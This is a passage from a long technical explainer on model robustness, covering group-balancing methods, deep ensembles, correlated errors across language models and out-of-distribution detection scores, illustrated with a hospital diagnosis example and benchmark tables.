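| Discarding until groups are equal | 89.1% | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | 87.1% | 80.5% |

With this tuning, ordinary training reached 85.5% on Waterbirds, nearly matching group DRO's result in the original study. Discarding data did at least as well as group DRO on Waterbirds and took about a seventh of the time to train. Group DRO's higher average came mostly from one dataset, on judging whether one sentence contradicts another, where it scored 78.0%, more than 8 points above any other method.

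The group labels mattered most for choosing the settings. When the researchers chose the settings without the labels, by average accuracy, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. Group DRO and ordinary training differ by only 7 points. A hospital that can label only some of its records should therefore start with the validation data, which is used to choose the settings.

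Many comparisons still do not tune the methods equally. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) takes most of its figures for competing methods from earlier papers, including 91.4% for group DRO on Waterbirds. That is 4 points higher than group DRO scored in the comparison with equal tuning.

The benefit also depends on why the group does badly. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared 20 methods on 12 datasets, with 16 random combinations of settings for each. In the main tests nobody had labelled the groups, so the methods balanced the classes instead. The table shows how balancing changed worst-group accuracy relative to ordinary training, depending on the main problem in the dataset.

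| Main problem | Balancing while learning the representation | Balancing only the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| A shortcut works for most cases | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| Some classes are rare | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Some kinds of case are rare within a class | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Some kinds of case are absent from training | −0.4 | −0.4 |

The set-up partly explains the lack of improvement in the third row, because balancing the classes does not make a rare kind of case within a class more common.

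These differences may explain why the results were less encouraging for the hospital records than for the bird photographs. Pfohl and colleagues found that neither balanced sampling nor group DRO generally improved on ordinary training. When they grouped patients by age, group DRO made predictions worse, particularly for younger patients. They concluded that improvement may require more data or less noisy measurements. Age and sex may not involve a shortcut as strong as the background in Waterbirds, so rebalancing may have little to correct.

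Raising worst-group accuracy can also lower precision, the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct. Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision. For instance, a model could find more of the young patients with heart failure by diagnosing it more often, including in many who have pneumonia instead.

### Missing and wrong labels

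When group labels are missing, some methods try to infer them from errors. *Just Train Twice* trains a simple model briefly, then repeats the examples it misclassified more often in a second round of training, on the assumption that they are mostly exceptions to a shortcut. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues found that, when methods were tuned equally, it averaged 74.1%, barely above ordinary training and below the 76.2% achieved by drawing examples from small classes more often. The misclassified examples can also include mislabelled records, which the second round would then emphasize.

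Designers without group labels can at least stop training when accuracy on the worst class is highest. This requires no extra labelling, because every training record already includes its class. When Yang and colleagues did this on six datasets, worst-group accuracy was only 1.8 points below the best they could have reached with group labels. When they stopped at the highest overall accuracy instead, it was 15 points below.

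Newer papers report further progress. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) reports that its method, without group labels, is competitive with last-layer retraining and better on the sentence task. *ProME* (2026) proposes inferring groups during training and choosing between models only after correcting their last layers. The evidence for these methods comes mainly from their designers, so an independent comparison with equal tuning would be more convincing.

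Wrong group labels can do a little harm or a lot. *Fair Dataset Distillation via Cross-Group Barycenter Alignment* (2026) tested this for a different task, compressing a dataset into a few artificial images without favouring any group. When half of the group labels were corrupted, a measure of the gap in error rates between groups rose from 13% to 18% on coloured digits, but from 16% to 38% on photographs of faces. Group DRO may respond differently.

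Correct labels can also be too coarse. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* reports that the worst-group accuracy of one leading method dropped by about 35% when the researchers changed the mix of people within the smallest group of celebrity photographs.

### Searching for groups that fail

Designers can also search a model's test results for groups with unusually many errors. One way is to check combinations of recorded attributes. With 20 yes-or-no attributes, there are 9,120 ways to pick three of them and a value for each. Another is to cluster the model's representations, which Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried with mixed results.

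When many groups are checked, some will look bad by chance. Suppose a model is wrong about 10% of patients in every group, and a hospital checks 200 groups of 25 test patients each. About seven groups will have six or more errors, an error rate of at least 24%. The hospital should therefore test any suspicious group on new patients before acting. A group whose true error rate is 10% has only a 3% chance of six or more errors among 25 new patients.

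A search also cannot show that the model fails on an illness that only one patient in the test set has, though a clinician who reviews individual errors may notice such a case.

### Types that no group contains

None of these methods can learn about a type of case that is absent from the data. A local model would have no records to train on, and partial pooling would return the overall estimate. Balanced sampling would have nothing to draw, and group DRO takes the maximum loss only over the groups that the designers listed.

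*BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020) built tests of this situation from ImageNet by training networks on some subtypes of a class and testing them on others. For example, a network might learn "dog" from some breeds and then have to recognize other breeds. Yang and colleagues included one of these tests, with 17 classes of living things. Ordinary training scored 27.7% on the worst class, and the best of the other methods in their main results scored 33.1%. Balancing did not help on average across the datasets with unseen kinds of case.

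An unseen combination of familiar features is easier to fix than a wholly new type. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) claims that last-layer retraining fails completely when a minority group is absent from the original training data. The grey-background test suggests this is too pessimistic, since that network had never seen a mismatched background but could still recognize the birds. Retraining the last layer would still require some mismatched images, so somebody has to notice the missing combination and collect examples.

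Dividing the data therefore helps most with groups that designers know about, that will recur, and that have enough data for the chosen method. With 20 features, a separate model may need hundreds of cases, while balanced sampling worked on Waterbirds with 56 images per group. The hospital could improve its diagnoses of heart failure in young patients by collecting more of their records and labelling them as a group. But however the hospital divided its pneumonia and heart-failure records, a model trained on them could not diagnose the patient with a blood clot in her lung.

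## Does combining several models help?

A hospital could also keep its records together, train several models on all of them and average the predictions. Researchers call such a combination an *ensemble* and the models its members. Averaging cancels errors that the members make in different directions, but for a patient unlike any in the records, every member may make the same error, which averaging cannot cancel.

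### How much averaging can remove

Suppose *M* models each predict how many days a patient will stay in hospital. Each model's errors average zero and have variance σ². The errors of any two models have correlation ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together. To get the variance of the averaged error, we add up the *M* variances and the *M*(*M* − 1) covariances, each of which is ρσ², and divide by *M*²:

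$$\frac{M\sigma^2+M(M-1)\rho\sigma^2}{M^2}=\rho\sigma^2+\frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{M}$$

With ten models, the result is 0.28σ² if ρ is 0.2, but 0.91σ² if ρ is 0.9. At ρ = 0.9, even a thousand models would leave 0.90σ².

The formula assumes that the errors average zero. If all the models err in the same direction on some kind of patient, averaging does not reduce the error they share. For example, ten models trained on adults might estimate a six-year-old's resting heart rate at 70 to 80 beats per minute. If the true rate is 95, their average of about 75 is 20 beats too low, and adding more models of the same kind would only make the wrong average steadier. Likewise, all 255 forecasts of Hurricane Lee from networks trained without strong cyclones failed to predict the storm's strength.

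Voting can even make predictions worse for exceptional cases. Suppose five models make independent errors, and each misclassifies 20% of ordinary patients and 70% of exceptional ones. A majority vote then misclassifies about 5.8% of ordinary patients and 84% of exceptional ones. If exceptional patients make up 5% of admissions, the overall error falls from 22.5% to 9.7%, so the hospital would see a large improvement even though predictions for exceptional patients got worse.

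Some ensembles cannot follow a trend beyond the range of their training data. A *decision tree* asks a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient is over 60, and predicts the average outcome of the training records with the same answers. If the records contain only adults, every age threshold lies between two adult ages, so a six-year-old has the same answers, and gets the same prediction, as an 18-year-old whose other features are identical. A *random forest* averages many such trees, each trained on a random variation of the data. Every tree's prediction is constant below the youngest training age, so their average is too.

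### The case for deep ensembles

Neural networks trained on identical data can still differ, because training starts from random weights and can end at many different solutions. A *deep ensemble* averages the predictions of several networks, each trained separately from different random starting weights. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) proposed deep ensembles as a simple way to get better estimates of a network's uncertainty. They also improved accuracy on ImageNet, where one network misclassified 22.2% of the test images, five networks together 19.1%, and ten 18.7%.

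Their results also show how much error the networks share. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the right answer, which counts as 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Summed over the classes, it was 0.317 for one network, 0.280 for five and 0.275 for ten. The scores for one to ten networks all fit the formula above almost exactly if about 85% of one network's squared error is shared. By that fit, infinitely many networks would lower the score only to about 0.27. (The shared part includes errors that no model could avoid, such as those on ambiguous photographs.)

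Lakshminarayanan and colleagues then tested their ensembles on classes absent from training. They trained networks on handwritten digits and tested them on letters, and trained others on photographs of dogs and tested them on images of other things. As they added members, the averaged probabilities on the unfamiliar images spread more evenly across the labels, so the ensemble was less confident. Every answer was still wrong, because none of the labels fitted the new images.

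The uncertainty was not high for every unfamiliar input. The members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like the digit 1. An unfamiliar input can resemble a familiar class, as a blood clot can resemble pneumonia, and so mislead all the members at once.

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) provided the strongest early evidence by comparing several methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images distorted in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five levels of intensity. Ensembles of ten networks were the most accurate on the distorted images. When the distortion was strong, their probabilities also matched the actual frequencies better than those of the other methods. Ensembles of five gave most of the benefit.

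Ensembles also did best on text and, at most levels of shift, on predicting clicks on advertisements. But every method's estimates of uncertainty, including those of ensembles, became less reliable as the shift increased. A common correction, which adjusts the probabilities using unshifted validation data, worked well on unshifted test data but poorly under strong shift. Checking an ensemble's probabilities on one hospital's patients would therefore give little assurance that they are reliable at another hospital.

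### Would one larger network do as well?

Ensembles take more computation to run than one of their members, so a fairer comparison is with a single larger network. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) used 137 CIFAR-10 networks of 32 designs and 78 ImageNet networks, which Miller, Taori and their colleagues had collected to study accuracy under shift. Abe and Buchanan's group also trained five copies of each of ten designs on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, and combined four copies at a time into ensembles. The shifted test sets included new photographs collected in the same way as the originals, ImageNet photographs of the CIFAR-10 classes, and artificially distorted images.

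Ensembles were more accurate than their members on both ordinary and shifted images. But when the researchers plotted accuracy on shifted images against accuracy on ordinary images, ensembles fell on the same line as single networks, so they had no effective robustness. The researchers found the same for the Brier score and other measures of how good the predicted probabilities were.

In a direct comparison, an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks and a single wider network both had Brier scores of about 0.084 on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and 0.210 on the new photographs. They also improved on a single ResNet-18 for largely the same images. The correlation between their improvements was 0.81 on the ordinary images and 0.76 on the new ones.

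Ovadia and colleagues had found that doubling the number of filters (pattern detectors) in a network did not improve its performance under medium or strong distortion. Abe and colleagues found that when a single network matches an ensemble on ordinary images, the ensemble has no further advantage on shifted ones. The two findings are compatible, because enlarging a network does not guarantee that it will match an ensemble. Abe and colleagues acknowledge that training a network that does can be difficult, and they still recommend ensembles as a reliable way to improve accuracy.

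*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) also gives a theoretical reason for the similarity. It studies a simplified network in which the first layer's weights are random and fixed, and training adjusts only the output weights. Each model has more random first-layer units than there are training examples, so it can fit every example exactly. Its prediction for a new input equals that of an infinitely wide network plus a deviation that depends on its random units. The researchers prove that these deviations average zero under mild assumptions, so averaging infinitely many of the models gives exactly the prediction of the one infinitely wide network.

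This result holds for every input, including those outside the support of the training data. The infinite ensemble therefore makes the same prediction for the six-year-old as the wide network, whether or not that prediction is right. With a small penalty on large weights, the two predictions are nearly identical.

Classical ensembles behave differently because their members are too small to fit all the data. Averaging many such small random models has an effect similar to penalizing large weights, which can improve predictions in a way that enlarging the model would not.

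The proof doesn't cover ordinary deep networks, which also train their earlier layers. Dern and colleagues tested such networks on 12,000 records of Californian housing and found that an ensemble and a single network with the same total number of weights had nearly the same error. Their comparison of image networks was less even. The single network was four times as wide as a ResNet-18, and since the number of weights grows roughly with the square of the width, it probably had far more weights than the four small networks combined. An ensemble may still be the better choice when the total number of weights is fixed.

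### Is disagreement a warning sign?

Unlike a single network, an ensemble also provides a measure of how much its members disagree. Many researchers expected this disagreement to reveal unusual inputs, because they thought training would force the members to agree on familiar cases but leave them free to differ elsewhere.

Abe and colleagues tested this by splitting an ensemble's uncertainty into two parts. They define the uncertainty of a prediction as 1 minus the sum of its squared probabilities. It is 0 when one class has all the probability, and largest when the classes are equally likely. For this measure,

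$$\text{ensemble uncertainty}=\text{disagreement}+\text{average uncertainty of the members}$$

where disagreement is the variance of the members' probabilities, added up over the classes.

Suppose one network assigns a probability of 90% to pneumonia and 10% to heart failure, and another does the reverse. Each has an uncertainty of 1 − 0.81 − 0.01 = 0.18. Their average prediction is 50% for each diagnosis, which has an uncertainty of 0.5, so the disagreement is 0.5 − 0.18 = 0.32. If both networks had predicted 50% for each diagnosis, the ensemble's uncertainty would also be 0.5, but the disagreement would be 0.

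The networks disagreed more on shifted images than on ordinary ones, as expected. But when the researchers compared images on which the networks had the same average uncertainty, disagreement was almost the same for both kinds. The remaining differences were only a few percentage points or not statistically significant. Disagreement had risen because the individual networks were less certain, and it added almost no information about whether an image was shifted once their average uncertainty was known.

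The theory of Dern and colleagues helps explain this. In their simplified networks, the variance among ensemble members equals the average squared difference between one member's prediction and that of the infinitely wide network. The variance therefore measures how much the prediction would change if the model were larger. That change can be small even for an input far from the data, because small and large networks can make the same mistake there. The variance matches a standard statistical measure of uncertainty in the special case where the random units follow bell curves, but the two differed substantially in simulations with ReLU units.

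*On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Xia and Bouganis, 2022) tested disagreement as an OOD score on larger images. Xia and Bouganis trained five networks on 200 ImageNet classes and tested them on nine sets of unfamiliar images, including plants and animals, textures, medical images and random noise. They measured uncertainty by *entropy*. Entropy is also highest when the classes are equally likely, and it splits into disagreement and average uncertainty in the same way. They also tried *energy*, a score that is high when a network's logits are all low. The table gives averages over the nine sets.

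| OOD score | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of a single network | 0.860 | 62.1% |
| Disagreement among five networks | 0.835 | 78.8% |
| Entropy of the averaged prediction | 0.882 | 58.0% |
| Average of the five entropies | 0.881 | 57.5% |
| Energy of a single network | 0.886 | 47.7% |
| Average of the five energies | 0.902 | 43.4% |

Disagreement among the five networks detected unfamiliar images less well than the entropy of a single network. On the plants and animals, disagreement missed 90% of the unfamiliar images, while the single network's entropy missed 59%. But the five networks did better than one when the researchers averaged their entropies or energies.

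Disagreement performs poorly because it can only be small when the individual members are very uncertain. With the hospital's two diagnoses, an ensemble's uncertainty on the squared-probability measure cannot exceed 0.5. Disagreement is the ensemble's uncertainty minus the average uncertainty of its members, so if that average is 0.4, disagreement can be at most 0.1. A patient for whom every network is uncertain therefore gets a low disagreement score, although that uncertainty is itself a useful warning.

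The exception among the experiment's nine sets supports this explanation. It consisted of images chosen because they had fooled a network into a confident prediction. The members were individually more confident on these images, so they had more room to disagree, and their disagreement was the best signal.

Averaging the scores helps for the same reason that averaging predictions does: different networks mistake different unfamiliar images for familiar ones. In *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2023) compared five networks that differed only in their random seed. With one detection method, the networks' FPR95s ranged from 46.6% to 84.7% on the same unfamiliar images, although similar sets of networks had almost identical accuracy on ordinary images. They report that averaging the networks' internal outputs made detection better and less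 dependent on the seed.

A hospital with an ensemble should therefore average its models' OOD scores rather than rely on how much the models disagree. This helps, but even the best score in the table misclassified 43% of the unfamiliar images as normal.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

Networks from the same training program might be too similar for an ensemble to work well. A hospital could instead query language models from several companies and accept a diagnosis only if they all give it. This would catch fewer errors if the models often make the same mistake.

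Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a question wrong. They compared every pair of models within each of two collections of multiple-choice results. Helm had 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions, and a collection from the company Hugging Face had 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions.

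| Collection | Same wrong answer | Expected if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|
| Helm | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same design agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. One model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

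These figures are not the ρ in the formula, and shared training is not the only possible cause. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others. A few answer keys may also be wrong, in which case good models would agree on an answer that is right. Both effects could grow with accuracy, because the questions a good model still misses are more likely to have a tempting wrong answer or a faulty key. But a tempting wrong answer also misleads an ensemble, whatever makes it tempting. The study predates the leading models of 2026, so it does not show how much their errors overlap.

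Shared mistakes also affect models that check each other's work. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading others, the grading model overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked their mistakes as correct whenever it had made the same ones. The overestimate was often larger for models from the same company as the grader. A second model is therefore a weak safeguard against misdiagnosis when both models confuse a rare illness with the same common one.

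### Making the members differ

The formula suggests that designers should make the members' errors less correlated, even if this makes each member slightly worse. If ten models each have an error variance of 1 and their errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.85, the variance of their average error is 0.865. If each model's variance rose to 1.2 but the correlation fell to 0.6, it would be 0.77.

*Bagging*, the classical way to create such differences, trains each member on a sample drawn with replacement from the training data. Each sample contains only about 63% of the distinct records. For deep networks, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that the loss of data outweighed the gain in diversity. Bagging is particularly unsuitable for rare cases. The hospital's only record of a 22-year-old with heart failure would be missing from the training samples of about 37% of the networks, so those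 networks could not memorize it.

An ensemble can instead combine networks with different designs. In *Neural Ensemble Search for Uncertainty Estimation and Dataset Shift*, Zaidi, Zela and colleagues (2020) train a pool of such networks, then build an ensemble one network at a time, always adding the one that most reduces the ensemble's loss on validation data. They measure diversity by dividing the share of images on which two members disagree by the members' average error. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, this ratio was 94.6% for the mixed ensemble and 76.7% for an ordinary deep ensemble. If each member were wrong about 5% of images, pairs would disagree on about 4.7% of images in the mixed ensemble and 3.8% in the ordinary one.

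Zaidi and colleagues report that their mixed ensembles were more accurate than deep ensembles on both ordinary and shifted data. But a model that improves on ordinary data usually improves on shifted data as well, so this result does not show that mixing designs gives extra protection against shift. Abe and colleagues tested that separately by combining four randomly chosen networks of similar accuracy, often with different designs. These ensembles also had no effective robustness, meaning they were no more accurate on shifted data than their accuracy on ordinary data would predict.

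A more promising approach gives each model different information. In *Robustness via Cross-Domain Ensembles*, Yeo, Kar and colleagues (2021) trained networks to estimate properties of indoor scenes, such as the distance to each surface. Each network received a different version of the photograph, such as only its edges, a greyscale copy or a blurred copy. A change in brightness hardly affects the edges, so the network that uses them can stay accurate when one that uses the original colours fails.

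Each network estimates the variance of its own error, and the system weights each network's prediction by 1 divided by that variance. If the colour network estimates a distance of 4 metres with a standard deviation of 2, and the edge network estimates 3 metres with a standard deviation of 0.5, the weights are 0.25 and 4, and the combined estimate is 3.06 metres. If the colour network were wrong but estimated its standard deviation as 0.2, its weight would be 25 and the combined estimate would be 3.86 metres.

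Yeo and colleagues found this kind of overconfidence in ordinary networks, whose estimated uncertainty did not rise enough when strong distortion ruined their predictions. Disagreement within deep ensembles also rose too little. They therefore trained the networks further on noisy and blurred images to give higher uncertainty estimates when their predictions were poor, and the improvement extended to other kinds of distortion. They report that the combined system was considerably more robust than a deep ensemble. The method works only if at least one version of the image keeps the necessary information and the system can identify that version. At the hospital, no version of an adult's record would contain the information about children that a model needs.

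*Weight averaging* combines the networks' weights instead of their predictions, producing one network that takes no more computation to run than a single member. This can fail completely when the networks were trained separately. For example, a small network that computes max(0, *x*) − max(0, −*x*) always outputs *x*, and a second network can compute the same function with its two units in the opposite order. Averaging their weights makes every weight zero, so the averaged network outputs 0 for every input. Designers therefore average networks that started from the same trained network and stayed similar to it.

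Averaging the weights of several networks still produces a single network, with the same limits far from the training data. The average can do better on unusual cases if one of the networks learned from wider data. For example, a designer might average the original CLIP with a copy trained further on a narrower set of photographs, to keep some of what CLIP had learned about drawings. Any gain on drawings would come from CLIP's original training data, since averaging only helps preserve what CLIP learned from it.

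Training can also force members to disagree by penalizing them for giving the same answer. If the hospital applied this penalty to patients whom all the members diagnose correctly, at least one member would have to become less accurate. Applying it only to unlabelled records from elsewhere, such as a second hospital, makes more sense. Two networks would then have to fit the first hospital's diagnoses while differing as much as possible on the second hospital's patients, so one might rely on the marker of heart strain and the other on age.

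Averaging these two networks' predictions would give a young patient with heart failure an intermediate probability, which is too uncertain to serve as a diagnosis. The disagreement is more useful than the average, because doctors can label the records on which the networks disagree to find out which network has the better rule. For the patient with a blood clot, one network might predict pneumonia and the other heart failure. Both would be wrong, but their disagreement could lead the hospital to pass her case to a doctor.

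## Can a model tell that a single input lies outside its training data?

A hospital with only one network has to use that network, the training records and a patient's own record to judge whether that patient is out-of-distribution (OOD), because it cannot compare several models' predictions. Most OOD scores for a single input use the network's output, the input's distance from the training data, or an estimate of how probable the input is.

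### Scores from the network's output

The simplest score is the *maximum softmax probability*, the probability that the network gives to its preferred class. If *z*ₖ is the logit of class *k*, then

$$\text{MSP}(x)=\max_k \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

and the system flags inputs for which this number is low. The *energy* score also takes the size of the logits into account:

$$E(x)=-\ln\sum_k e^{z_k}$$

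The system flags inputs with high energy, which are those whose logits are all low. Energy is the negative of the *log-sum-exp* of the logits.

Suppose a network with three classes gives one input the logits (4, 0, 0) and another (12, 8, 8). The gaps between the logits are the same, so the top probability is 0.965 for both. The energy, which is the negative log-sum-exp of the logits, is about −4.0 for the first input and −12.0 for the second, so the first looks more unusual.

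That conclusion is right if unfamiliar inputs produce weaker logits, as they often did in the experiments of Kang and colleagues, but it is wrong for the mistyped temperature of 101 °C. In the small ReLU network that diagnosed patients from temperature, the gap between the logits was 2 at 41 °C and 32 at 101 °C. If the lower logit is 0 in both cases, the log-sum-exp is about 2.1 at 41 °C and 32 at 101 °C. By both scores, the impossible record then looks more familiar than the real patient.

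### Scores based on distance

The *Mahalanobis distance* measures how far an input's representation is from the nearest class average, allowing for how the representation normally varies:

$$M(x)=\min_c\,(h(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h(x)-\mu_c)$$

Here *h*(*x*) is the representation, μ_c is the average representation of class *c*, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each number in the representation varies within a class and which numbers vary together. Suppose a representation has two numbers, each with a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. One patient is 2 above the class average on both numbers, and another is 2 above on the first and 2 below on the second. Their ordinary distances from the average are equal, but *M* is 4.2 for the first patient and 80 for the second, because the second patient's combination of values is very rare.

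The formula treats each class as a single cloud of points and assumes that all the clouds have the same shape. *Nearest-neighbour distance*, the distance from *h*(*x*) to its *k*-th closest training representation (the tenth, for example), doesn't assume this, so it can handle a class made up of several separate clusters. But the score is weaker when representations vary in many independent directions, because the distances between them become nearly equal.

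The neighbours' labels can also help. In *How to know when machine learning does not know*, Papernot and Frosst describe a method that finds a patient's nearest training records in every layer of a network, counts how many have a label other than the predicted one, and compares this count with those for a separate set of ordinary patients. If 12 of a patient's 30 neighbours have a diagnosis other than the predicted one, and only 4% of ordinary patients have more than 12 such neighbours, the prediction has a *credibility* of 4%. In one test, a network trained on handwritten digits classified many images of printed letters with medium to high softmax confidence, but the credibility of its predictions for the letters was consistently low.

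Credibility depends on whether an input's nearest neighbours agree, not on how close they are. If a six-year-old's nearest records all belong to 18-year-olds with pneumonia, a diagnosis of pneumonia gets high credibility, even if those records are far from the child's.

The *one-class support vector machine* needs no diagnoses at all. It computes

$$g(x)=\sum_i \alpha_i\,k(x_i,x)-\rho$$

and flags an input if the result is negative. The kernel *k* again measures similarity to training record *i*. Training chooses the weights αᵢ and the cutoff ρ so that the accepted region fits closely around the data, and the designer sets the largest share of training records that may fall outside it. With a Gaussian kernel, the sum approaches zero far from the data, so the machine flags every sufficiently distant patient instead of giving them the more common diagnosis. With many features and a wide bandwidth,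 though, one dangerously abnormal value still hardly changes the sum.

### Why foreign images can look more likely

A *generative model* learns the distribution of its training data, usually so that it can produce new examples. Some also compute a probability density *p*(*x*) for any input. Flagging low-density inputs can fail to detect foreign ones, although it seems the most direct method. Models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of pictures of animals and vehicles, give higher densities to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. Models trained on pictures of clothing likewise give higher densities to handwritten digits than to clothing. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) compares two explanations for these failures.

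The first is the *typical set hypothesis*. House numbers might have a high density under the true distribution of CIFAR-10 images but lie in a region with so little volume that the dataset contains none. The patient with exactly average values on 1,000 features lies in a similar region. If this hypothesis is right, a detector should flag any input whose density is unusually low or unusually high.

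The second explanation is that the models have estimated the density wrongly. Zhang and colleagues prefer it because the first explanation requires that the process behind CIFAR-10 could produce a house number, which they find implausible even with unlimited samples. If that process cannot produce house numbers, their true density under it is zero, and a perfect model would detect them all.

A very small error is enough to cause the failure. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. Suppose a model puts 99.9% of its probability in a region that contains the real images and 0.1% in a foreign region. If both regions are cubes and the foreign one has sides 1% shorter, its volume is smaller by a factor of about 3 × 10¹³, so the model's density there is about 26 billion times higher. The misplaced 0.1% lowers the average log-density of real images by only 0.001, so correcting it would barely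 improve the training objective.

A better model is therefore not necessarily a better detector. Li and colleagues trained generative models of several sizes on photographs of celebrities and used them to detect CIFAR-10 images. Beyond a certain point, models that fitted the celebrity photographs better were worse at detecting the CIFAR-10 images. This doesn't count against the second explanation, because a model's fit to celebrity photographs is a poor guide to the densities it gives to anything else. Li and colleagues also tested a modern image generator trained on ImageNet, which failed badly at detecting close-up photographs of textures. It could often reconstruct these photographs accurately from noisy copies, although it had never trained on them.

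Li and colleagues add that even the exact density *p*(*x*) is the wrong quantity for detecting foreign inputs, because the probability that an input is foreign depends on the ratio *p*(*x* | foreign)/*p*(*x*). In their example, ordinary inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and foreign ones a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the ordinary inputs flags values far from 0 in either direction and has an AUROC of 0.86. A model that wrongly places the centre far below 0 flags only high values and has a higher AUROC, 0.92.

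Density also depends on how the designer records the data, since putting a blood marker on a logarithmic scale can change which patients have the lowest density. Measures of typicality similarly depend on which summaries of the data the designer chooses. With 1,000 independent bell-curve features, a patient exactly 1 standard deviation above average on every feature is at a typical distance from the mean, but the average of the 1,000 values is about 32 of its own standard deviations too high. A patient at the exact mean has a typical average but a highly abnormal distance. The choice of summaries depends on which exceptions the designer expects.

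### Can one score detect every kind of exception?

Zhang and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, every score computed from a single input fails to detect some foreign distributions, even if it uses perfect knowledge of the ordinary distribution. A score reduces an input to one number, and a foreign distribution can differ from the ordinary one without changing that number's distribution. For example, a fair coin tossed 100 times produces every sequence of heads and tails with equal probability. A density score therefore gives every sequence the same value, and has an AUROC of 0.5 for detecting a faulty machine that always produces the same sequence. A score that counts heads would detect a machine that produces only heads, but not one that always alternates.

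The proof doesn't rule out detecting particular kinds of exception. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang and Li (2024) ask when a training method can learn to detect new classes from ordinary examples alone. Roughly, a problem is *learnable* if some method gets as close as desired to the best detector among its candidates as the number of examples grows, whichever of the permitted foreign distributions the new inputs come from. Fang and Li derive a condition that every learnable problem must satisfy, and prove that learning is impossible under certain assumptions. They also find practical settings where those assumptions fail, and give necessary and sufficient conditions for learning in them.

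Foreign inputs are hard to detect when they overlap with ordinary ones. For example, a model trained only on pneumonia and heart-failure records may receive measurements that could come from a patient with pneumonia or from one with a blood clot. Whether it should flag them depends on how common those measurements are among clot patients, which cannot be estimated from the training records, however many there are.

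Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that several negative results become positive when the definition of learnability is relaxed. *Uniform* learnability requires one number of examples, fixed in advance, to be enough for every problem in a family. *Non-uniform* learnability lets that number vary from one problem to another. Under this weaker guarantee, enough records would eventually give the hospital a good detector, but the hospital might not be able to calculate beforehand how many it needs.

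### How well do the scores work?

Benchmarks usually separate *near* OOD inputs, which belong to new classes that resemble the training classes, from *far* OOD inputs, which look very different. *AOE* (2026) reports these results for the maximum softmax probability on OpenOOD, a widely used collection of such benchmarks.

| Familiar images | New images | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 0.88 | 48% |
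| CIFAR-10 | Far | 0.91 | 32% |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 0.80 | 55% |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 0.78 | 59% |

For the networks trained on CIFAR-100, the far images were slightly harder to detect than the near ones. *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.79 on each of the four far sets, so no single set causes this result. A network can therefore make a confident prediction on an image that a person would easily recognize as foreign.

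The best score depends on the network. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) includes results for a vision transformer, an image network that processes a picture as a sequence of patches. These are the transformer's average results over two near-OOD test sets for ImageNet.

| Score | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.62 | 93% |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.74 | 82% |
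| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.74 | 70% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.79 | 66% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.80 | 65% |

The relative version subtracts the input's distance from the training data as a whole, which reduces the effect of variation common to all classes. Flagging inputs at random would give an FPR95 of 95%, so energy was almost useless at this threshold. But in Xia and Bouganis's experiment, energy was the best score for a single network.

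In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) looked for a pattern in such reversals. They compared 22 scores on networks trained on four small image datasets, and sorted the foreign images into near, mid and far groups by their distance from the familiar ones in CLIP's representation. They gave a score no credit for flagging familiar images that the network had misclassified. For each combination of network and group, they identified the scores that were statistically tied for first place.

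| Group | VGG-13, a convolutional network | Fine-tuned vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar images the network misclassifies | Scores based on class probabilities | Scores based on class probabilities |
| Near | Energy and largest logit | No consistent winner |
| Mid | Energy, and comparisons with class averages or boundaries | Mostly reconstruction error |
| Far | Comparisons with class averages, boundaries or neighbours | Mostly the part of the representation that ordinary variation does not explain |

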